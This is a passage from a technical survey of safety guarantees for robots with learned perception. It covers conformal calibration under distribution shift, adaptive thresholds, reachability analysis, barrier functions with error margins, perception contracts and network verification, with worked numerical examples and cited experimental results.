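A conformal guarantee relies on exchangeability. Moving the robot to another building breaks this assumption, and fitting a new camera can too. Even a careful attempt to repeat the original conditions may fail. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedure. The accuracy of published classifiers fell by more than 11% on the new ImageNet images.

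The robot can also cause the shift itself. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) used 192 single-step predictions that a world model made for recorded movements of a real robot arm. The model's errors were larger when the arm moved further. A 90% bound calibrated on a sample weighted towards small movements held in only 55.0% of cases when tested on a sample weighted towards large movements, although the arm, camera and world model were the same.

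A safety filter can cause this kind of shift whenever it intervenes. Suppose a designer calibrates a robot while it drives steadily past people, then adds a filter that brakes near them. People now react to a robot that stops in front of them, and the predictor receives images that were not in the calibration runs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous* distribution shift, one caused by a change in the robot's own controller. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the calibration runs for their own filter may not include its recovery actions.

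### Weighting the calibration data

*Weighted conformal calibration* gives more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new conditions than in the calibration data. In an example with two groups of inputs, like one in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a robot's position error is below 10 cm in corridors and spread evenly between 10 and 50 cm in doorways. Doorways make up 10% of the calibration cases but 50% of cases in a new building.

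The ordinary 95% bound leaves out the largest 5% of calibration errors. These are the upper half of the doorway errors, so the bound is 30 cm. In the new building, half of the doorway errors still exceed 30 cm, but these larger errors now make up 25% of all cases instead of 5%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with the ratio

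*w*(*x*) = (density of input *x* in the new conditions) / (density of *x* in the calibration conditions).

The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for doorways and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for corridors. For a new input *x*, calibration case *i* receives the weight

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / (Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)).

The remaining weight goes to an infinite score, which stands in for the unknown error of the new case. The bound is the smallest score at which the weights add up to 1 − *α*, where *α* is the allowed failure rate. With plenty of calibration data, the bound in the example rises to about 46 cm. A tenth of doorway errors exceed that, and these make up 5% of all cases in the new building.

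The guarantee requires the exact ratio, and the calibration conditions must be able to produce every input the robot will meet. The relationship between the input and the true value must also stay the same. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, which they resampled to create a known shift. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%.

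Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is 360 for the 1,000 cases in the doorway example. Weighting can also make the bound infinite, which happens with a 5% allowance when *w*(*x*) is more than a nineteenth of the summed calibration ratios. With 99 calibration cases and an average ratio of 1, the bound is infinite for any input more than 5.2 times as common in the new building as in the calibration data.

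The 95% is again an average over calibration sets. A guarantee for one particular set can require much more data if it depends on the largest ratio. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. A bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

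### Why the ratio is hard to obtain for images

Nobody can write down the probability density of camera images, so designers estimate the ratio with a classifier that tells old images from new ones. If they train it on equal numbers of both and it gives image *x* a probability *h* of being new, the estimated ratio is *h*/(1 − *h*). A probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. This method needs images from the new building but no true distances or positions, so somebody could collect the images by pushing the robot around by hand.

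However, a classifier can usually tell two buildings apart, for example by the carpet. If no calibration image shows the new carpet, the true ratio is infinite for every image that shows it, and no weighting can make up for the missing cases, even if the carpet has no effect on the predictor's errors. When *h* is close to 1, small errors in *h* change the ratio greatly, since *h* = 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and *h* = 0.999 gives 999.

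A designer can avoid this by calculating the ratio from a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance to the wall. This works only if the errors at a given speed and distance follow the same distribution in both buildings, which a dirty lens or a glass door would prevent.

Mittal and Gupta restored their world model's coverage this way, from 55.0% to 90.9%. Their test was favourable because they created the shift using a single number, the size of the arm's movement, and their classifier used the same number. Even so, the 500 calibration cases had an effective size of only 73.

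They also proved that when the ratios are inexact, coverage is at least 1 − *α* − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true new distribution and the estimated one assign to the same event. Capping every ratio at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125, but it also raised TV from 0.9% to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%. On a real robot, the designer wouldn't know TV. A bound based on the classifier's excess loss, which a designer could at least try to limit using held-out data, guaranteed only 66.5% coverage in the case where actual coverage was 90.9%.

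When a robot changes its policy, the ratio is the product of two others. The first is how often the new policy reaches a state relative to the old one, and the second is how often it chooses a given action there relative to the old one. The designer may know the second ratio exactly but has to estimate the first. If the old policy never braked hard and the new one does, the second ratio is infinite for that action. The result also covers only single-step predictions, so it gives no guarantee for a whole run.

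### Covering every nearby distribution

In *robust calibration*, the designer chooses a distance *ρ* and doesn't need the ratio. The threshold's guarantee then holds for every distribution of scores within *ρ* of the calibration distribution. One distance that Cauchois and colleagues use is half the average of (*w* − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where *w* is now the ratio of the scores' new density to their old density. This distance is zero when the distribution of scores stays the same.

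If a threshold covers a fraction *β* of the calibration distribution, the lowest coverage it can have at any distribution within *ρ* is

*g*(*β*) = *β* − √(2*ρβ*(1 − *β*)),

or zero if this is negative. Setting *g*(*β*) to 0.95 and solving for *β* gives the fraction that the threshold has to cover. The table shows the result for a robot car that overestimates the time to collision by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The last column gives the fewest calibration scores for which the bound is finite.

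| Distance *ρ* | Calibration errors to cover | Bound on the overestimate | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.82 s | 19 |
| 0.01 | 97.3% | 0.96 s | 36 |
| 0.05 | 98.6% | 1.11 s | 74 |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 1.19 s | 115 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 1.42 s | 438 |

The bound grows fairly slowly here because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. If the predictor were occasionally wrong by ten seconds, a bound that covered 99.8% of errors could be too large to be useful.

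Unlike weighting, robust calibration also allows the relationship between images and true values to change, but it has to guard against shifts in every direction. In the doorway example, going from 10% to 50% doorways is a distance of 0.89. A robust threshold for that distance has to cover 99.87% of the calibration errors, which takes about 750 scores. The weighted threshold covers 99% of them because it uses the fact that only doorways became more common.

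The hard part is justifying a value for *ρ*. Cauchois and colleagues call this choice a "longstanding problem" and describe their own method for estimating plausible shifts as heuristic. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this approach to a failure monitor for a simulated robot arm, and its guarantee also depends on a known upper limit on the shift. Measuring the shift in a new building would require prediction errors computed against known true values there, and a designer who had enough of those errors could calibrate on them directly.

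Past moves provide a better justification. If a company has measured the distance for 19 earlier buildings, the distance for the next one has at most a 5% chance of exceeding all of them, provided the buildings are exchangeable. Someone who knows the buildings can judge whether that assumption is reasonable, which it wouldn't be for the first building with glass walls. If the new building produces errors of a size that never occurs in the old one, the distance is infinite.

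### Imprecise neural networks

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, also seek a guarantee for a whole family of distributions. Their *imprecise neural network* consists of several networks, and its output is the range from their lowest prediction *L*(*x*) to their highest *U*(*x*). Training penalizes true values outside the range by their squared distance from it, and adds a penalty of *β* times the width of the range. (This *β* is a training setting, unrelated to the one above.)

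At the best solution, the average amount by which true values exceed *U* is at most *β*/2 under every distribution in the family, and the same holds below *L*. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of exceeding *U* by more than *λβ* to (*β*/2)/(*λβ*) = 1/(2*λ*). Adding the other side gives

P(*L*(*x*) − *λβ* ≤ *y* ≤ *U*(*x*) + *λβ*) ≥ 1 − 1/*λ*.

With *λ* = 20, this is 95%. The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that training has fully minimized the worst-case loss. Neither assumption is easy to check for a neural network trained on samples.

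Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robots, predicting each robot's average reward from its starting state. They calibrated the conformal methods on starting states from a mixture of regions and tested all the methods on states drawn evenly from the full set. The target was 95% coverage.

| Method | Coverage across the ten robots | Robots below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 91–100% | 6 |
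| Robust conformal, distance 0.01 | 94–98% | 2 |
| Robust conformal, distance 0.02 | 95–99% | 0 |
| Robust conformal, distance 0.04 | 98–99% | 0 |
| Imprecise neural network | 99–100% | 0 |

The imprecise network met the target without requiring anyone to choose a distance, but its intervals were often much wider. On an inverted pendulum, its interval was 35 times as wide as the ordinary conformal one, mostly because of the fixed margin *λβ* on each side. Robust calibration at a distance of 0.02 also met the target on all ten robots, with narrower intervals on seven of them, but a designer wouldn't have known in advance that 0.02 was enough.

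The shift in this test was mild. Ordinary conformal intervals still covered 93–97% of cases, so the results are weak evidence about a change as large as a new building. The inputs were also lists of 4 to 47 numbers from a simulator, and nobody has an equally simple way to define the set of all images a camera might take.

### When each new plan changes the data

If a robot's own plan causes the shift, the designer at least controls how much the plan changes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply this idea to a car near pedestrians. The car keeps a safety distance calibrated to how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. But when the car changes its plan to keep that distance, the pedestrians may behave differently, and then the calibrated distance no longer applies.

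Their method starts with a distance known to be safe, such as 2 metres. The car drives many times using that distance, and the method uses the recorded errors to calibrate a new one for the current plan. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds a margin for the pedestrian's reaction to the change. If the calibrated distance is 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next distance is 1.5 metres. The car then collects new data and the process repeats. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin for the same reason.

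The 0.3 metres is the weak point because it comes from an assumed limit on how strongly pedestrians respond to a change in the car's behaviour. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a limit. A pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement when the car speeds up slightly would exceed it.

The method also needs a lot of data. Its formula requires at least 600 drives in every round to give 95% confidence that the distance covers at least 95% of cases. An exact calculation would require 59, the same number as for failure-free trials, so a tighter formula could reduce the number of drives needed.

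Other methods give up some of the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for their role in choosing the policy, which again requires a ratio. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recalibrates after each change. This process converges under certain conditions, but coverage isn't guaranteed after each intermediate update.

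### Adjusting the threshold after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about how conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every observed error. At step *t*, the threshold covers a fraction 1 − *α*ₜ of the stored errors, and *α*ₜ then changes to

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *α* is the target failure rate, *γ* the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, each uncovered step lowers *α*ₜ by 0.04, which raises the threshold. Each covered step raises *α*ₜ by 0.01.

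When *α*ₜ falls to zero, the threshold becomes infinite, so the next step is covered and *α*ₜ rises again. When it goes above 1, every step counts as uncovered and it falls. It therefore always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives

|(uncovered steps)/*T* − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γT*).

The bound holds for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary. Cao and Bansal use a 20% target and a step size of 0.05 on a robot arm that runs at 15 steps a second. If *α*₁ is also 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.85/(0.05*T*) = 17/*T*. Over 100 steps, or about 7 seconds, the bound allows 20% + 17% = 37% of steps to be uncovered. Over 1,000 steps it allows 21.7%. Over an hour it allows just above 20%, or about 10,800 uncovered steps.

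The bound also doesn't limit when the uncovered steps occur. Under the update rule, at most 24 of the first 100 steps can be uncovered, fewer than the general bound allows, but they can be the last 24 in a row. If the first 76 steps are all covered, *α*ₜ rises from 0.20 to 0.96, and the threshold shrinks until it covers only 4% of the stored errors. The robot can then be wrong about its surroundings for 1.6 seconds just as it reaches the glass door. After a longer run of covered steps, about 40 of the next 100 can be uncovered.

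This worst case is contrived, because errors would have to keep shrinking for 76 steps. A more ordinary case is a sudden change while *α*ₜ is at 0.2. If every new error exceeds the threshold, the threshold becomes infinite after five uncovered steps. These steps take a third of a second, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 67 cm. The robot may have enough room to avoid a crash, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it does.

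An infinite threshold is also no use for choosing an action, so Cao and Bansal cap it. This weakens the guarantee, because some errors may exceed the cap. With the settings for their real arm, their theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 75% that no more than 62 of 100 steps are uncovered. With the cap, the guarantee also depends on the runs being exchangeable, an assumption that adaptive calibration was meant to remove.

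Changing the step size replaces one problem with another. With *γ* = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the slack for a 20% target is 161/*T*, so the bound allows all of the first 200 steps to be uncovered. With *γ* = 0.5, the slack is only 2.6/*T*, but a single uncovered step at *α*ₜ = 0.2 makes the threshold infinite for the next three steps. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later versions that address the choice of step size.

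Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about short-term coverage, but it requires knowing the size of the shift, among other things. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) acknowledges that these assumptions can't reasonably be expected to hold in practice and derives a bound without them.

The main example was forecasting the daily volatility of share prices, where the method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows. In this setting, a forecaster who misses one day can try again the next.

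### If the first serious error is fatal

Adaptive calibration is a poor primary safeguard for a robot that can't survive its first serious error, because it widens the threshold only after errors have occurred. It suits a robot whose early errors are harmless, such as one that moves slowly through open space and can check each prediction long before it reaches an obstacle. The designer also needs a reliable way to measure those errors, and a camera alone may not provide one in front of a glass door.

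A fragile robot needs its margin before it enters the new conditions. Weighting can provide this if the change is in something the robot measures, such as its speed, and the calibration data include enough similar cases. For a new building or camera, it is usually safest to collect new calibration runs under those conditions, with a person ready to stop the robot. Nineteen complete runs are enough for a 5% allowance, and the designer then doesn't have to estimate a ratio or justify a distance. But the runs don't represent unsupervised use if a new filter or the supervisor's interventions change how the robot behaves.

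Robust calibration can add a margin for smaller changes after that, such as new furniture or winter light. The robot can run adaptive calibration alongside it and use whichever threshold is larger. The margin can then widen after a run of unexpected errors but can't shrink below the robust one when errors are rare.

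## Following perception error through the control loop

A designer can calibrate a bound on a network's errors, for example that the reported position will stay within 10 cm of the true position throughout 95% of runs. This bound alone does not show that the robot is safe, because errors feed back through the robot's movements and can cancel out or build up, depending largely on the controller.

### The additive error model

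The usual approach describes the network's output at step *k* as

*y*ₖ = *g*(*x*ₖ) + *v*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is the robot's true state, *g*(*x*ₖ) is the part of the state that the network should report, and *v*ₖ is the perception error. Geng and colleagues add two more equations. The controller chooses the action *u*ₖ = *h*(*y*ₖ), and the robot then moves to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ). The designer knows *h* and *f*, so the camera, the lighting and the network affect the analysis only through *v*. A safety proof then needs a bound on *v* but no description of the images.

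Suppose a robot steers towards the center of its lane. Its state *x* is its offset from the center in metres, and at each step it corrects half of the reported offset:

*x* next = *x* − 0.5(*x* + *v*) = 0.5*x* − 0.5*v*.

If the error never exceeds 0.1 m, each step halves the offset and adds at most 0.05 m. A robot that starts 0.2 m from the center is within 0.15 m after one step and within 0.125 m after two, and this bound approaches 0.1 m over further steps. If the lane leaves a margin of 0.3 m on each side, the robot stays in it.

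Suppose the designer raises the error bound to 0.4 m as a precaution. The same calculation then shows only that the offset settles within 0.4 m, which exceeds the margin, so the proof fails even though the robot has not changed. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that the robot is unsafe, and an error bound that is too wide can make a safe robot impossible to verify.

How far the robot drifts off center depends on the controller and the order of the errors, as well as their size. If the robot corrects 1.6 times the reported offset instead of half of it, errors of 0.1 m can build up to an offset of 0.4 m. With the original controller, a constant error of 0.4 m pushes the robot towards an offset of 0.4 m, but an error of the same size that switches sign at every step leaves it only about 0.13 m off center.

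The model doesn't describe what causes *v*. A real error may depend on the robot's position, the weather and the previous image, so the bound has to hold in all the conditions where the robot will drive. If a network fails to detect the car ahead, it reports no distance, so there is no *v* to bound. The model also doesn't fit end-to-end policies, which have no intermediate state estimate. Because the proof relies on a known *f*, a result for a dry floor doesn't cover a wet one, however accurate the network is. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* avoids *v* by modelling how the state determines the image, but this requires a model of the scene.

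### Reachability analysis

In the lane example, a line of algebra was enough. For most robots, designers use *reachability analysis*, in which a computer follows a whole set of states forward in time:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state, such as offsets from −0.2 to 0.2 m.
2. Add the error bound to get every output the network could give, here −0.3 to 0.3 m.
3. Find every action the controller could choose for those outputs, here −0.15 to 0.15 m.
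4. Find every state those actions could lead to.
5. Check whether any of these states is unsafe. If none is, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Adding the ranges in step 4 gives offsets from −0.35 to 0.35 m, which is outside the margin. The true range is only −0.15 to 0.15 m. The sum is wider because it includes the case where a robot 0.2 m to the right moves another 0.15 m to the right, which would take an error of 0.5 m.

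Verification tools reduce this waste by tracking how the quantities depend on each other. Geng and colleagues use *Taylor models*, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the lane example the polynomial is exact, so the set shrinks to the correct 0.15 m. With a neural-network controller or more complicated motion, the error intervals are not zero and tend to grow with each step. The resulting *reachable set* may be too large, which can prevent a proof, but it includes every state the robot could reach under the assumptions.

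If the bound on *v* holds throughout a run with at least 95% probability, the robot stays inside the reachable sets throughout the run with at least that probability. The analysis of the controller and the motion covers every case, but the final guarantee is still statistical because the error bound is statistical.

### Error bounds that vary with the state

Suppose the lane robot's perception error is at most 0.1 m when the robot is within 0.15 m of the center and at most 0.4 m elsewhere. A single bound for the whole lane would have to be 0.4 m, and the proof would fail. The proof succeeds with two bounds, because a robot that starts within 0.15 m of the center is within 0.125 m after one step and never reaches the region where the error can be larger.

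Geng and colleagues (December 2025) apply this idea to image and lidar systems. They divide the states into regions and split the allowed failure rate among them, equally or unequally, much as a designer can split it among time steps. For each calibration run, they record the largest error in each region, and conformal calibration turns these values into one bound per region. Splitting a 5% allowed failure rate equally among seven regions requires at least 139 calibration runs that visit each region, compared with 19 for a single bound.

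To choose the regions, they look for cuts along the state variables that minimize

Σᵢ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *n*ᵢ *η*ᵢ,

where *η*ᵢ is the error bound for region *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of recorded steps in it, and the inner sum covers those steps. The factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so early steps count more. Any excess width in an early reachable set carries over to all the later ones.

A *genetic algorithm* searches for good cuts. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and refills the group by combining pairs of survivors and randomly moving some of their cuts.

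Geng and colleagues first tested their method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a second chooses the thrust. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They compared their method with an existing one that sets a separate bound for each time step. The table shows the results for equal shares and for the time-based version with the smallest reachable sets.

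| Error bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Widest set | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but took five times as long to compute. Using two regions did much worse than the time-based bounds, so dividing up the states helps only if the regions separate large errors from small ones.

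The network had trained on sharp images but ran on blurred ones, which Geng and colleagues describe as a distribution shift. However, the calibration and test runs had the same kind of blur, so the experiment didn't test a shift after calibration.

In the second test, a one-tenth-scale racing car used lidar to take a corner, and the region-based method had only a small advantage. The best region-based sets had a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based sets, and the proven distance from the walls was 20.95 cm instead of 19.82 cm. The region-based error bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, so they were wider than a 95% guarantee requires. This is probably partly because adding up the regions' failure rates counts a run that fails in two regions twice.

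The racing car also shows why the calculations take so long. Its controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the reported error. When a reachable set contains both signs, the computer has to follow both possibilities, and each can split again later. Sets also split when they cross the border between two regions. When there are too many branches, Geng and colleagues group those whose midpoints are close and replace each group with one set that contains them all.

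With at most 25 branches, the calculation took 49 hours and proved only that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. With at most 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and didn't improve the distance, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied. The model of the car's motion also assumes that the tires never slip.

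### Staying near the training data

The error model in these tests goes back to *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers a robot with known linear dynamics and a network that is accurate near its training data. The robot has to stay near that data for its perception to remain accurate, but the argument that it will stay there assumes accurate perception. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which this circular argument holds.

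Let *R* be the largest error on the training data, and suppose the error grows by at most *S* for each unit of distance from a training state, up to a distance *r*. Then

error ≤ *R* + *S* × distance.

The distance in turn depends on the error. Let *d* be how far the robot would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and let *Φ* be the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause. Then

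distance ≤ *d* + *Φ* × largest error.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

largest error ≤ (*R* + *Sd*) / (1 − *SΦ*),

provided that *SΦ* is below 1 and the distance stays within *r*. (The published theorem has *d* in place of *Sd*, which makes no difference when *d* is zero.) The designer can therefore choose a controller with a small enough *Φ*, although such a controller usually follows its planned path less closely.

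For the lane robot, *Φ* is 1, since errors of up to 0.1 m can cause an offset of up to 0.1 m. Suppose all the training images come from the center of the lane, where the robot also starts, and *R* is 0.05 m. With *S* = 0.5, the error stays below 0.1 m. With *S* = 0.9, the bound is 0.5 m, which is too large for the lane. With *S* = 1, the network may output "center" wherever the robot is, so the robot never corrects its position. With *S* = 1.2, the network may output an offset on the wrong side, and each correction then makes the true offset 10% larger. Dean and colleagues proved that for some systems, as in this example, the condition on *SΦ* can't be relaxed.

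To check *S* on real images, the designer has to take pictures at many points around each training state and measure how quickly the error changes between them. With a three-dimensional state and a spacing of a tenth of the radius, this takes about 1,000 images per training state. The largest slope between sampled points may still underestimate the true maximum, so the method adds a margin. That margin depends on an assumed limit on how sharply the error can change between neighbouring images, which no finite set of images can establish. The theorem also assumes that the state alone determines the image, or at least that changes such as noise have a bounded effect on the network, so results measured at noon may not apply at dusk.

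Dean and colleagues tested the method using dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA and simplified equations for the car's motion. Standard controllers drove the car away from the training data, and its position estimates then failed. Controllers designed with the theorem kept the car close to that data. They warn that resampling the data, a common way to measure the uncertainty of an average, typically doesn't give a reliable estimate of a maximum.

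The theorem requires *S*, a limit on how fast the true error can grow between images. An uncertainty estimator doesn't supply this limit, because it only gives a number for each image.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A *control barrier function* *B* is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a simple version, the controller allows only actions for which

rate of change of *B* ≥ −*aB*,

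where *a* is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary of the safe set but has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If *x* is its distance from the wall in metres, then *B* = *x* − 0.5. With *a* = 1, the robot may approach at no more than *x* − 0.5 metres per second, which is 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 m. If the network overestimates the distance by 0.2 m, the controller still lets the robot approach at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is already 0.5 m from the wall.

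Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for such errors. For an image *y* and the state estimated from it, the controller allows an action *u* only if

estimated rate of change of *B* − *ε*(*y*)(*c*₁ + *c*₂‖*u*‖) ≥ −*aB*,

where *ε*(*y*) is an upper limit on the error for that image. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ limit how much the terms of the condition can change when the state changes. In the wall example, *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 0. With *ε* = 0.2, the speed limit becomes the estimated distance minus 0.7, so a robot at the true limit of 0.5 m stops even if its estimate is 0.2 m too high.

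By the theorem, the robot never leaves the safe set if the error never exceeds *ε*(*y*) and, for every image, some action meets the condition. A large *ε* can rule out every action. This is less of a problem for a robot that can stop than for a Segway, which has to keep moving to balance.

The team therefore calculated the largest error each state can tolerate and used it to work out how much training data to collect. They modelled the error as at most *Lγ* + *σ*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training states within a distance *γ*, and *L* and *σ* are constants. With *L* = 1, *γ* = 0.05 and *σ* = 0.5, keeping the error below 0.1 requires more than 100 training images near every state. They could link this formula to a proven high-probability bound for one class of simple regression methods, but not for neural networks in general.

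They tested the controller on a simulated Segway. A regression model, trained on 800 images, estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with a margin of *ε* = 0.2. The largest error in the second run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit, so the theorem didn't strictly apply even in this successful test. They had also estimated the constants by sampling a grid of states, which can miss the largest values.

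On real images, the hard part is justifying *ε*(*y*). Testing on held-out images gives only the largest error among those images, but the theorem needs a limit for every image the camera might take. An uncertainty estimator gives a separate number for each image, as *ε*(*y*) requires, but nothing guarantees that this number is at least as large as the actual error.

### Perception contracts

A designer can also start from the safety requirement and work out which errors the robot can tolerate. A *perception contract* lists the outputs that the network may give in each true state. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such lists for a simulated lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. For the contract to prove safety, it has to meet two conditions:

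- **Correctness:** any output on the list keeps the robot within a chosen set of safe states.
- **Conformance:** the network's actual output is always on the list.

For the lane robot to stay within 0.3 m of the center, *x* − 0.5*y* must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The reported offset *y* can therefore be anything from 2*x* − 0.6 to 2*x* + 0.6. At the center, errors of up to 0.6 m in either direction are harmless. When the robot is 0.3 m to the right, the network may overstate the offset by 0.9 m but understate it by at most 0.3 m. A single bound on the size of the error can't represent this difference.

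Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into cells and fitted a linear function to the network's typical output in each one, which accounts for any consistent bias. An optimizer then found the largest safe radius around that output. They checked correctness with a tool that analyzes the controller's program code, without needing any images.

Conformance is the part that depends on images, and they could only measure it. In some conditions more than 90% of the network's outputs were on the list, but in others the share was much lower. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because their test images sampled states and conditions evenly, while a real robot would encounter some far more often than others.

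A robot in use doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up the list. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the contract by finding the set of states that could have produced the network's output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. They generate the set by sampling from a Bayesian neural network. Their theorem guarantees safety if the set always contains the true state.

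The tests used simulated cars that had to stay in their lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real networks. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened the drives by an average of only 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

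In the other 12 scenarios, the set failed to contain the true state at least once. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, less often than the theorem requires. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although the roads, weather and networks were the same. Judging how safe a car will be therefore requires information about its controller as well as a figure such as 91.2%.

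Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that nobody had examined what happens to these contracts when the images change. Their method replaces the fixed list with probabilities. For each cell of the state space, they estimate how often errors of each size occur and put a confidence interval around each estimate. A program then calculates the lowest probability of a safe run consistent with all the intervals.

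For a new environment, they collect more runs with known true states and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. For example, if the interval for large errors in a cell runs from 4% to 7%, and 20 of 100 new images from that cell have large errors, the old result almost certainly doesn't apply in the new environment. The final statement gives a probability of safety and a level of confidence in it, such as 90% confidence that the robot completes a run safely at least 95% of the time.

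The method takes the median confidence across cells so that cells with little data don't dominate the result. But up to half of the cells can be worse than the median, and one of them may contain the glass door. And the theorem covers only the stricter version, which uses the worst cell.

The model also samples the environment's effect on the image independently at every step, but glare can last for many steps. Suppose 5% of the lane robot's images have an error of −0.4 m. If the robot starts at the center, three such errors in a row take it outside its 0.3 m margin. The chance of getting these errors in any three given steps is about 0.01% if the errors are independent, but close to 5% if they come from glare that lasts several seconds.

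### From an uncertainty estimate to an error bound

All of these methods need a limit on the error, in physical units, that holds at every step in the conditions where the robot drives. An estimator that only ranks errors well, like the ensemble for the four-legged robot described earlier, doesn't provide this.

Conformal calibration can supply the missing scale. The designer records the largest ratio of the true error to the network's reported uncertainty *s* in each calibration run. Conformal calibration uses these ratios to choose a multiplier *q* such that the error stays below *qs* throughout at least 95% of new runs from the same source. The designer can then use *qs* as *ε*(*y*) in the barrier condition. With *q* = 2 and an estimated distance of 2 m from the wall, the robot may drive at 1.4 m/s if *s* is 0.05 m, but only at 0.9 m/s if *s* is 0.3 m.

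This works only while the robot is running. Lindemann and colleagues distinguish *online verification*, which starts from what has already happened in a run, from *offline verification*, which covers the whole system before use. An offline calculation like the one for the racing car can't use *s* directly, because the images that determine it don't exist yet. It needs a bound that depends on the state, which the designer has to obtain from runs with known true states. With that bound, the proof no longer requires the uncertainty estimate.

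Even online, the multiplier can't correct an estimate that stays small when the error grows. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the calibration runs, *q* may stay small, and the robot has no extra margin in runs of that kind. The calibration runs must use the same controller, including the margin.

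## Proving properties of the network by computation

Tests and conformal calibration evaluate a network using sampled cases. A *network verifier* is a program that instead tries to prove by calculation that a trained network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. For example, a designer could take one photo of a wall a metre away, let every pixel vary by up to 1% of the brightness range, and check whether the network's distance estimate ever exceeds 1.2 metres.

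The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property) or no answer, often because it ran out of time. Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the network on them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an annual contest for verifiers. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the claimed counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero.

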